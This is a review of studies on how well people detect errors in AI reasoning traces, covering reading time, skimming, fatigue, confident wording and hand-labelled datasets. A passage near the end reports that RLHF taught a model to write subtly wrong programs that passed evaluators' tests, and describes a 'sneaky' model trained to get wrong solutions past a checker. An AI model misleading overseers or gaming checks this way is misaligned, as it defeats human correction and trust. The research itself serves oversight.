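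In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand the links between steps. They used traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence. They turned off the randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could cause a change.

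Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw the sentence the model wrote after the deletion. They chose the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and those who took longer did no better.

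Readers often agreed on a wrong answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right in only 40% of cases. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 figure is below chance, so the sentences that looked important to readers of those traces tended to be the wrong ones.

Levy and colleagues take this as evidence that people misread how a model uses its own text. It is weaker evidence about error detection, as one of their examples shows. In it, a runner named James does 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted it, the model started planning instead of stating the length. But a person checking the trace would want to know where the 60 metres came from, and it came from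 the problem. A reader who chose the sentence that restates the problem would be marked wrong on the test, even though that is a sensible way to check the claim.

The same distinction applies to *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, in which Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks for analysing reasoning traces. Most of the tasks involve predicting what a model will do next, detecting the effect of an intervention on it, or identifying statistical properties of its output. Human reviewers often did no better than chance, but the researchers had picked tasks on which a language model reading the trace also did badly. The results also don't show whether a person can spot a false calculation. These two studies do show that people who can follow a trace as prose may still be wrong about what drove the model, which matters more for finding hidden motives than for checking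 algebra.

### The effort of reading a raw trace

Raw traces are also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate traces. The traces were for questions about which facts in a passage held true at the same time. Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace. One group of 25 read raw DeepSeek R1 traces, and another read correct traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. The remaining groups read summaries or explanations of the R1 traces that another model had written.

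| Rating | Raw R1 traces | Summaries of R1 traces | Program-made correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion (out of 5) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 |

Readers rated the raw traces worst on every measure of interpretability, and the differences from the program-made traces are too large to attribute to chance. Bhambri and colleagues call the figures medians, but they are probably averages, because a median of whole-number ratings could not be 3.46.

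Length alone cannot explain the ratings, because the program-made traces were also better organized and contained only the relevant facts, while the summaries were under 100 words and in a different style. Participants might have rated a long but orderly trace much higher. They also only rated the text, and Lim and colleagues found that people do not always locate errors best in the format they like best.

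Still, the ratings fit what the nine users told Chen and colleagues. Several found the trace too long and repetitive to form a clear picture of it, and asked for shorter versions with the assumptions and turning points marked. Readers under that strain may start to skim and so leave some steps unjudged.

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag to address these complaints. Sixteen people tried it on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. One of them said finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool works better than reading plain text, but no group read the same traces in plain text for comparison, and they did not report how many errors users found.

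## Skimming, fatigue and the search for rare errors

Readers can't catch a mistake in a step they haven't read, and reading all of a long trace takes time. The traces that He and colleagues collected averaged 4,418 tokens, or about 3,300 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average silent reading speed of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction. At that speed, reading a trace of average length once would take about 14 minutes. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, so most would need between 11 and 19 minutes.

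### Reading time and checking time

Those speeds are for people reading for comprehension or pleasure. Brysbaert excluded proofreading studies and an old kind of speed test that is closer to checking a trace. In the speed tests, students read short paragraphs and marked the one word in each that spoiled the meaning. They read about 309 words per minute on text for primary-school children, but only 130 to 212 on college-level text.

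The table applies several speeds to the same 3,300 words. The checking pace comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which plain-text readers spent about 12 seconds on each step of a school problem. The number of steps, about 156 per trace, comes from the 13 long traces that Chen and colleagues split into sentences. The skimming and scanning speeds are estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, which Brysbaert cites.

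| Way of reading | Speed | Time for one trace |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for particular words | 650 words per minute | 5 minutes |
| Skimming for the main ideas | 450 words per minute | 7 minutes |
| Ordinary reading of non-fiction | 238 words per minute | 14 minutes |
| Spotting a wrong word in college-level text | 130 to 212 words per minute | 16 to 25 minutes |
| Checking every sentence like a step in a school problem | 12 seconds per sentence | 31 minutes |

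About 90 of the 156 sentences made a checkable claim, and a reader who could pick those out immediately would need 18 minutes instead of 31. Hard mathematics would probably take longer, because a line of algebra can have few words and still need working out on paper.

Participants in the short-trace experiments spent about a minute on each item, enough time for an average reader to get through 7% of a 3,300-word trace. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit, so their readers stopped when they were satisfied, but they still finished all ten solutions in under 11 minutes. Reading one long trace at normal speed takes longer than that, so the experiment cannot show how carefully people check during a longer task.

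Many traces are longer still. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) describes a DeepSeek trace of 7,344 words that went back and forth between methods and ended in a wrong probability. The model wrote it in 275 seconds, while an average reader would need 31 minutes to read it. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) cite a small DeepSeek model that averages over 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions, or about 47 minutes of reading.

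Watching the trace as it appears does not help much, because models write faster than people read. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) displayed reasoning at 20 words per second to imitate commercial chat products. That is 1,200 words per minute, about five times ordinary reading speed. People cannot read faster than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding, according to a review that Brysbaert cites. Anyone who wants to check such a trace has to go back to it after the model has finished.

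### Whether people open traces

Surveys suggest that many users rarely or never review a model's reasoning. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, asked 16 people who used chatbots more than once a week how often they did. Two answered never, nine rarely (one to three times in ten), two about half the time, two more often than that, and one always.

The nine experienced users surveyed by Chen and colleagues, mostly researchers or developers, looked at traces more often, and only one rarely reviewed them. Both samples are tiny and rely on self-reports. The difference between the two results probably reflects who took part.

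The companies that run these products have much better data. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, stopped showing the model's thinking by default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that "most people don't look at it". He gave no figures, and the company had another reason for the change, because hiding the thinking also made the tool faster.

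Several users replied that they did read the thinking. Most of them read it to steer the model rather than to check its logic. One stopped the model when its thinking headed in the wrong direction, and another used the thinking to find instructions missing from the prompt. A third had written a program that interrupted the model when words such as "pragmatic" appeared. These uses don't require the reader to judge whether each step is right.

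Experiments tend to hide skimming, since researchers take steps to make participants read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the researchers showed the explanation word by word and did not let participants answer until it was complete, partly to discourage skimming and skipping. A hit rate from an experiment like that will overstate how often users catch errors when they can go straight to the answer.

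### What skimmers lose

Some people open a trace and then skim it. One of the 16 participants in the study by Pang and colleagues said that paying attention to the plain trace took "a lot of cognitive effort", and spent less than a minute on it. A participant in the study by Felder and colleagues worried about missing valuable insights "because I just give up on reading it". These remarks show that skimming happens, but not how many errors readers miss because of it.

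Eye-tracking gives a better idea of what skimming involves, though the evidence is from ordinary text. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, recorded people's eye movements as they read single pages normally, read them thoroughly, skimmed them or checked their spelling. Skimmers made longer jumps, paused more briefly and skipped more words than normal readers. They spread their time evenly over the page and understood less of it.

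An error in a trace may be a single wrong digit or a missing "not", which a skimmer can easily miss. If skimmers of a trace also spread their time evenly, they would give a paragraph that restates the problem as much attention as the step on which the answer depends. They might not, because a single page gives readers little reason to concentrate on one part, whereas in a ten-page trace they might read the beginning and the end and skip the middle.

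In the same study, readers who checked spelling were slower than normal readers and skipped fewer words, but understood less. Only the thorough readers, who took longer and reread more, understood more than normal readers. So reading slowly is not enough if the reader is focused on the surface of the text. Someone who checks each line of algebra for slips may catch a wrong sign but miss that the argument leaves out a case.

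Suppose a reader has five minutes for a 3,300-word trace and notices 66% of errors in the steps they read, the figure from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. At ordinary speed, they will read about 36% of the trace. If they choose the passages blindly, they will find an error roughly 24% of the time. Skimming the whole trace in the same five minutes would do better only if the reader still noticed more than 24% of errors at nearly three times the normal speed.

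### Fatigue and wandering attention

People who watch for occasional signals over a long period tend to miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In the classic demonstration, from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

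Reading a trace may not be like watching Mackworth's pointer, because readers set their own pace, can stop or go back, and have something to think about. Reading speed also seems to stay steady in longer tests. Brysbaert expected people to read faster in short tests than in long ones, but found no evidence that they did.

One study in that review comes close to testing error detection over time. In 1955 the psychologist Miles Tinker gave students the easy version of the spot-the-word test for 30 minutes instead of the usual 1.75. They averaged 317 paragraphs, or 317 words per minute, slightly faster than the usual 309. Students made almost no mistakes on this material, so half an hour of looking for wrong words did not noticeably tire them.

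But Tinker's students had an easy text, knew that every paragraph contained exactly one wrong word, and found one about every six seconds. A person checking a trace may read for ten minutes without finding an error, and can't be sure there is one. Mackworth's observers were in a similar position, so they are probably the better guide to how people check a long, mostly correct trace.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and measured how often their minds wandered. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare targets. If the same is true of reading, a reader could look at every word of an error and still miss it.

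Studies of trace reading have mostly avoided fatigue instead of measuring it. Zhou and colleagues kept their sessions short to avoid tiring readers. Felder and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour but included three traces, questionnaires and an interview, and they did not ask anyone to find planted errors. We still do not know whether readers catch a smaller share of errors in the fourth thousand words of a trace than in the first.

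### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is now called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with no other change to the task, can raise the share people miss from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Untrained searchers can miss 40% or more when at most one display in ten contains a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

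Caruso and colleagues describe two changes in how searchers decide. Searchers demand more evidence before calling something a target, which also reduces false alarms, and they give up sooner on displays where they have found nothing. They do not become worse at telling targets from other objects.

In signal detection terms, a rise in misses from 10% to 30–40% corresponds to raising the threshold for objecting by about 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. With the same shift, a reader who notices 66% of errors would notice only 27–37%. False alarms would fall from one correct step in 100 to between one in 1,000 and one in 2,500.

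A reader may be wise to accept missing many errors in exchange for clearing between 90% and 96% of correct hundred-step traces instead of 37%. That depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

Errors were common in the experiments with the most encouraging results for human readers. The share of flawed solutions was nine in ten in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, half in Nguyen and colleagues', and about 43% in Lim and colleagues' error task. If rare errors in text are easier to miss, as rare targets in images are, people checking a reliable model will do worse than those participants did.

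How rare errors are depends on whether one counts traces or steps. In a search experiment, the searcher gives one verdict on each display, which either contains a target or is empty. If a whole trace is like a display, errors need not be rare, since Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in about half of the solutions with right answers to their hardest problems. If each step is like a display, one error in 156 sentences is a prevalence of 0.6%, below the 1% to 30% that Caruso and colleagues counted as low. Someone who reads step by step and finds each one correct is probably closer to searching a series of displays than a single one.

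The low-prevalence effect may not carry over to reading traces, mainly because readers seldom find out whether they were right about a step. People who classify things one at a time become more reluctant to report rare targets when they learn after each answer whether they were right. Without that feedback, they may instead stretch their idea of what counts as a target. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on matching faces and spotting road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. After a long run of sound steps, some trace readers might start objecting to steps that are merely clumsy, which would mean more false alarms instead of more misses.

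Feedback is not always necessary, though. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T, and students received no feedback on the ordinary displays. Students found more of the Ts in these displays when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each response. The extra displays raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that this increase helped, not the feedback.

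Most other attempts to undo the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several:

- showing searchers which parts of the display they had not yet looked at
- making them wait before answering
- splitting the display in two

Findings are mixed on whether a second searcher helps. Rewards may help, since searchers in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal. In earlier research by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also helped, but they increased false alarms.

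An organization that employs people to check traces could apply the successful method by mixing in some traces with planted errors, just as airports project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students search for both Ts and Os, extra displays mainly helped them find the letter that appeared most often in those displays. By analogy, a reader who often sees planted arithmetic slips may get better at finding arithmetic slips but no better at noticing a missing case.

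Another possibility is to ask readers to name the most doubtful step in every trace, rather than whether it contains an error. In one experiment, the low-prevalence effect disappeared when searchers had to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. But someone must then decide whether the chosen step is wrong, and the effect returned when another team added such a decision to the search task.

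All these experiments used images. The low-prevalence effect is well established in image search, including among radiologists and airport screeners, but we can only guess how large it is in people reading reasoning traces.

### Reading only the steps that matter

A reader who could tell which steps led to the answer might be able to read those carefully and ignore the rest. Much of a trace consists of rechecks and abandoned attempts, and Lee and colleagues found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps in deriving the answer.

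Reading only selected steps would beat reading everything if people can choose the steps well. Suppose a reader picks 33 steps out of 100, and those 33 contain the important error 90% of the time. With the same 66% chance of noticing the error and a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the reader would find it 59% of the time instead of 66%. But they would correctly raise no alarm on 72% of correct traces instead of 37%, and would take a third of the time.

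Felder and colleagues provide some support for the idea. They had a language model sort the steps of three DeepSeek-R1 traces by purpose. Verification and refinement made up 65% of the steps for a school mathematics problem, 88% for a reading-comprehension question and 46% for a logic puzzle. One participant remarked that the model had solved all three problems before this phase began. A reader who stopped at that point in the mathematics trace would have skipped about two thirds of the steps.

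These problems were easy, however. Seventeen of the 18 people who saw a plain trace correctly judged the final answer, and they could have done so without reading the trace. On a hard problem, the model may change its answer while refining it. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, a reader who skipped everything after the first answer would have missed the mistake that made the final answer wrong.

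People also have trouble identifying what each part of a plain trace does. When Felder and colleagues asked readers what share of a trace the model had spent on verification, the typical estimate was off by 14.6 percentage points. Eleven of the 18 readers could identify the step at which the model became confident in its answer. With diagrams that grouped the steps and displayed the shares, the typical estimation error fell to 0.3 points, but readers did not finish significantly faster.

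It is harder to judge which steps matter than to classify them. Lim and colleagues' participants agreed only weakly on which step contributed most to the answer, even in traces of about four steps. A reader can choose more reliably by starting from the final answer and tracing each value it uses back through the steps that produced it. This lets the reader skip abandoned attempts without having to judge them, but it will not reveal a case missing from the trace.

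## How fluent and confident prose affects error detection

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. People are more inclined to judge a statement true when it is easy to read or familiar, although neither makes it more likely to be true. Language models write smooth, well-organized prose whether or not their reasoning is sound, so readers could miss errors because the prose is fluent.

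Making a trace harder to read is unlikely to make people check it better. In 2015, Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the results of the best-known experiment on fluency and reasoning errors with 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that the font made no difference to how many mathematics puzzles people solved. The original experiment, run by the psychologist Adam Alter and colleagues in 2007, had suggested that difficult text makes people think harder. Alter's team gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Among students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font.

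Readers may accept a flawed trace because it is fluent, because they already agree with its conclusion, or because they haven't made the effort to check it. Most experiments on model explanations change several of these factors at once.

### Confident wording and missing steps

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to changing only the wording. The study used 400 everyday moral scenarios, each an image with a short description, from a collection that labels the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable by majority view. GPT-4 wrote chains of reasoning, half leading to the majority verdict and half to the opposite one.

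The researchers then planted one of three kinds of error in some of the chains. They removed a sentence that the verdict depended on (omission), made one sentence conflict with an earlier one (contradiction), or added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description (hallucination). They recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon's online piecework marketplace. Each person read one chain and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The chains were short enough that the median participant finished the whole task in under seven minutes.

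The table shows the share of readers who reported an error. Each figure in the two middle columns comes from about 100 people, so it could be off by up to ten percentage points.

| Reasoning | Verdict matched the majority view | Verdict went against it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 16% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 40% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 65% |

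Readers caught about 40% of omissions, a much lower rate than for either of the other types of error, perhaps because a missing step leaves no false sentence to notice. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have seen the gap but thought the missing point too obvious to mention.

The wording of the question may have contributed too. When the researchers asked a language model the same general question, it caught 31% of omissions, 75% of contradictions and 82% of hallucinations, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. When they gave it definitions of the three errors, it caught 79% of omissions with no increase in false alarms. The human readers had only the general question, and definitions might have helped them too.

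Park and colleagues had GPT-4 add different markers of certainty to the same reasoning. Confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "obviously", hedged versions used "might" and "perhaps", and neutral versions used "likely" and "suggests". The versions differed in length by 1.5 tokens on average. Readers also rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

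| Tone | Reported an error, majority verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Trust, majority verdict | Trust, opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% | 3.58 | 1.78 |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% | 3.60 | 1.67 |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% | 3.54 | 1.76 |

Readers reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, while their trust barely changed. Hedging made almost no difference compared with neutral wording.

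The paper presents these percentages as detection rates averaged over the three kinds of error, but they appear to also include the sound chains. For majority verdicts, the three tones average 35%, which matches the average of all four rows in the first table. The three flawed rows alone average 46%. The same is true of the opposite verdicts. The tone figures therefore combine errors caught with false alarms, and a confident tone may have reduced both.

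However, fewer false alarms cannot explain the whole drop, because with majority verdicts only 4% of readers objected to sound reasoning, and that figure could not fall much further. If the groups were of equal size, the share of flawed chains that readers caught must have fallen by at least five points between the neutral and confident versions, and by about nine if false alarms stayed the same. Chance could account for some of this. Averaged over both kinds of verdict, the gap between neutral and confident wording is about nine points, with a margin of error of about eight, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

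These percentages should not be applied to mathematics. Most people form an opinion on a moral scenario immediately, and the reference label for the verdict is a majority opinion. Readers could check an invented detail by glancing at the picture. Someone reading a long derivation may have no opinion about the answer and only earlier steps to compare each step with. Readers' difficulty noticing omissions seems more likely to extend to mathematics, since a proof can also leave out a case.

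Raw traces also have a less consistent tone than these chains. A model may write "wait" or "hmm" many times before answering, and hesitate over steps that turn out to be right. A summary can remove that hesitation, so confident wording may affect people who see only summaries more than people who read the original.

### Agreeing with the conclusion

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the verdict affected error reports more than the tone did. Readers were more likely to report an error when the verdict went against the majority view, and reports of errors in sound chains of reasoning rose from 4% to 27%.

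But an unwelcome verdict mainly made readers more willing to object, and did not make them much better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. Readers reported contradictions 51 points more often than they objected to sound reasoning when the chains reached majority verdicts, and 55 points more often when they reached the opposite verdicts. For omissions, the difference fell from 27 points to 21.

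Readers who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors (correlation −0.29) and trusted the system much more (0.82). Causation could run in either direction, because noticing an error is a good reason to disagree. The comparison between verdicts is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the verdicts at random.

In mathematics, a reader may already have an idea of the answer because they have solved the problem themselves, seen the answer elsewhere or made a rough estimate. This usually helps them notice a wrong answer. It can also make them miss faulty reasoning that leads to the right answer, because they have less reason to look for a mistake when the answer matches what they expected.

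### Explanations compared with independent evidence

A model's explanation could still be worth reading if it made wrong answers easier to recognize. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Nineteen undergraduates each judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with the model's worked solution. They could not use scratch paper or a calculator, and had at most four minutes per answer.

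The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the solution. With about 150 judgments of each kind, the true effect of the solution could be anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. The students had passed a screening test that required them to judge worked solutions and find the wrong steps. They could judge most answers without help, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who cannot solve the problem.

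Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

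Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and chance could explain the differences. Acceptance varied much more. People accepted 71.5% of answers with the full article, 64.7% with the retrieved passages and 86.5% with the explanations. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures are enough to work out what share of wrong answers each group rejected:

share of wrong answers rejected = ½ × [1 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.30].

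| What readers had | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Average time per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three retrieved passages | 81% | 16% | 33.0 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25.4 seconds |

People given explanations accepted most of the wrong answers and almost all of the right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as the signal detection statistic d′, was about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for people given the passages and 2.0 for people given the full article. The explanations mainly made people less willing to object. Anyone who cares more about catching errors than about avoiding false alarms would still be much worse off with them.

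It is hard to tell how much of this was due to persuasive prose. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that model to justify every answer, right or wrong. Participants therefore had a sensible reason to defer to what they believed was an independent check, even if its style did not affect them. The model also sometimes departed from its prompt and explained why an answer was wrong, so some of the 40% may be cases in which readers followed the explanation.

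People given explanations were also the fastest, which fits the idea that they put in less effort. When the answer was a single short fact, the type of supporting material made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, which take more work to check, people were less accurate with explanations than with the full article.

The retrieved passages came from the source, so a reader could compare them with the model's answer, but a reasoning trace usually contains only the model's own argument. For a mathematics problem, a closer equivalent would be a separately written solution, a textbook theorem or the result of a calculation.

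### Solving problems with a trace in view

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied how traces affect people solving problems by giving 559 participants ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI model at least once per question before choosing their own answer. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full reasoning trace first and could press a button to reveal the answer, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer.

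The researchers used GPT-5 for the answer-only and summary groups. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, for the full-trace group because GPT-5's full traces are not available. They chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored five.

| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
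| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

All three groups beat the model, but the full-trace group beat it by only about half a problem, while each of the others beat it by more than one. People in every group overestimated their scores, and their estimates had almost no relation to their actual scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

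Fernandes and colleagues suggest that smooth-reading traces gave people a false sense of understanding. They found that participants who rated the experience as more interesting and exciting tended to overestimate their scores more. However, they did not measure or vary how easy the text was to read, and they collected the ratings and score estimates after participants had finished the problems, so the analysis cannot show that one caused the other.

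The groups' estimates of their own scores also count against this explanation. The full-trace group thought it had solved 7.91 problems, almost exactly the same as the answer-only group's estimate. It overestimated by more because it solved fewer problems. Not everyone found the raw traces fluent, either. About 10% of the group found them a burden, and one participant called the responses "so incredibly long". Low effort seems at least as plausible. About 35% of the full-trace group used the model as their main source of answers, while 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning.

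The full-trace result may also reflect the change of model or the order, since people saw the trace before the answer. The comparison between answers and summaries is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced both. Summaries increased trust without improving scores. Similarly, Lim and colleagues' participants felt most confident with a format in which they often failed to find the error.

Participants in this experiment were asked to solve problems, not to look for errors. When the model was wrong, they gained a point only if they doubted its answer and chose the right one. The scores therefore don't measure how many of the model's mistakes people noticed, since someone who correctly distrusted the model but chose another wrong answer gained nothing.

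### Training models to win approval or to be checkable

Training can affect how easily people spot a model's errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This rewards correctness only to the extent that raters can recognize it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that evaluators made more mistakes judging a model's output after ordinary RLHF than before it. The training was not intended to make the model deceptive. On a programming task, the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. These programs contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. They were also less readable, so fluency cannot explain why they were harder to judge.

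Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Over repeated rounds, they trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the small model would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that it would also accept. As training went on, people working under a time limit checked the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately.

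Training with a prover-verifier game can make a model's solutions easier for people to check, but the same method can teach a model to hide its mistakes. Readers would not be able to tell which kind of model wrote a solution from how clear it seems to them. In 2026 Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed a modified version of the game to reduce what they call the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when its output is made easier to check.

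Zhu and colleagues also studied the effects of training, but used language models as raters instead of people. They tested an open model, Tulu 3.1, at successive stages of its training. On grade-school problems, they looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted when shown no solution. When also shown the solution, the raters caught 71.7% of these wrong answers before Tulu 3.1 was trained on preferences between responses, and 60.2% afterwards.

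Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training made the faulty solutions sound more convincing. It may instead have removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. The wrong answers differed between the two stages, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better prose from the effect of errors that are harder to spot. The sample is also small, since it includes only the wrong answers to 200 questions.

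The same team rewrote solutions in a simpler, more structured or more professional style without changing the final answer. On grade-school problems, all three styles made the raters less accurate, and simplifying had the largest effect. On competition problems, the results were mixed. This is some evidence that smoother prose can hide mistakes, but the raters were language models rather than people, and a rewrite may also drop a detail that would have revealed a mistake.

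A different kind of rewrite worked better, in which a model compared each solution with several alternatives and added warnings where they disagreed. The raters became more accurate on both sets of mathematics problems, mainly because they caught more wrong answers. The rewrite gave them new information, and seeing several versions of a solution may have helped the people in Lim and colleagues' experiment in the same way.

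### Separating fluency, agreement and effort

To test fluency, researchers would need to give different people the same flawed reasoning in smoother or rougher prose, keeping the steps, error, answer and length the same. Fernandes and colleagues propose a follow-up study that varies fluency at a fixed length. The test would also need an error-free counterpart of each version. Without these, a fall in reported errors could mean that readers had become worse at detecting errors or merely less willing to object, as with the tone results in *Critical or Compliant?*.

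| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The wording, with the steps, answer and length unchanged | Readers miss more errors in smoother prose, even when they spend the same time on each step |
| Prior agreement | Which answer the reader expects, with the trace unchanged | Readers object less to both flawed and sound reasoning when the trace reaches the answer they expect |
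| Low effort | Payment for accuracy, or a minimum time on each step | Readers catch more errors, and differences due to wording shrink |

Researchers could randomly assign readers an expectation about the trace's answer, for example by telling some that another solver reached the same answer and others that the solver reached a different one. Asking readers for their own answer before they see the trace would show who already agreed with it, but people who get the answer right are probably also better at checking reasoning. Comparing them with everyone else would therefore not separate the effect of agreement from that of ability.

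Fluency and effort are harder to separate, because fluent prose may cause readers to miss errors by leading them to check less. Showing readers one step at a time for a fixed period would help. If readers still missed more errors in fluent prose, skimming could not be the whole explanation. They might still pay less attention during that time, so asking them to restate or recalculate each step would be a stronger test.

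Such an experiment would take a lot of reading time with long traces. If readers catch 50% of the errors in rough prose and 40% in smooth prose, researchers would need about 385 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with each reader judging one trace. Adding error-free versions of both would bring the total to about 1,540 readers. At 14 minutes for a trace of 3,300 words, a single read-through by each person would take about 360 hours in total, not including time to check the steps.

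## What projects that label errors by hand show about human readers

Researchers who build or test step verifiers need solutions in which someone has already marked the mistakes. Labeling 200 solutions to competition problems for *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of work. The annotators on such projects are usually trained, screened and paid, and they have written rules about what counts as an error, so they should do better than the students and online workers who took part in most of the experiments described so far.

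Human annotators' accuracy is hard to measure because their judgments become the reference labels, so there is nothing to score them against. Most projects can report only how they chose their annotators and how often those annotators agreed.

### Two early projects

The best-known hand-labeled set is OpenAI's PRM800K, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It contains about 800,000 judgments of single steps from 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. Annotators judged about 11 steps per solution on average, and for about 95% of the set they stopped at the first wrong step.

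Before the main phase, each annotator labelled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the wrong steps. OpenAI admitted only people who agreed with those marks at least 75% of the time. It then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of ten rounds of work and removed annotators whose quality fell too far. Lightman and colleagues report the 75% minimum but not how well the admitted annotators did afterwards.

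The labelers also had an easier job than most readers of a trace. They knew the correct final answer, and about 87% of the solutions in the main phase ended in a wrong answer, so they usually knew there was an error to find. Someone reading a trace to decide whether to believe its answer doesn't know whether it contains an error.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues made a smaller set called BIG-Bench Mistake for their 2023 paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. It contains 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 model on five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. People labelled 1,200, and a program labelled nearly all the rest. At least three annotators without special expertise read each of the 1,200, stopping at the first error, and the majority decided the label. The traces averaged between 5 and 12 steps, depending on the task.

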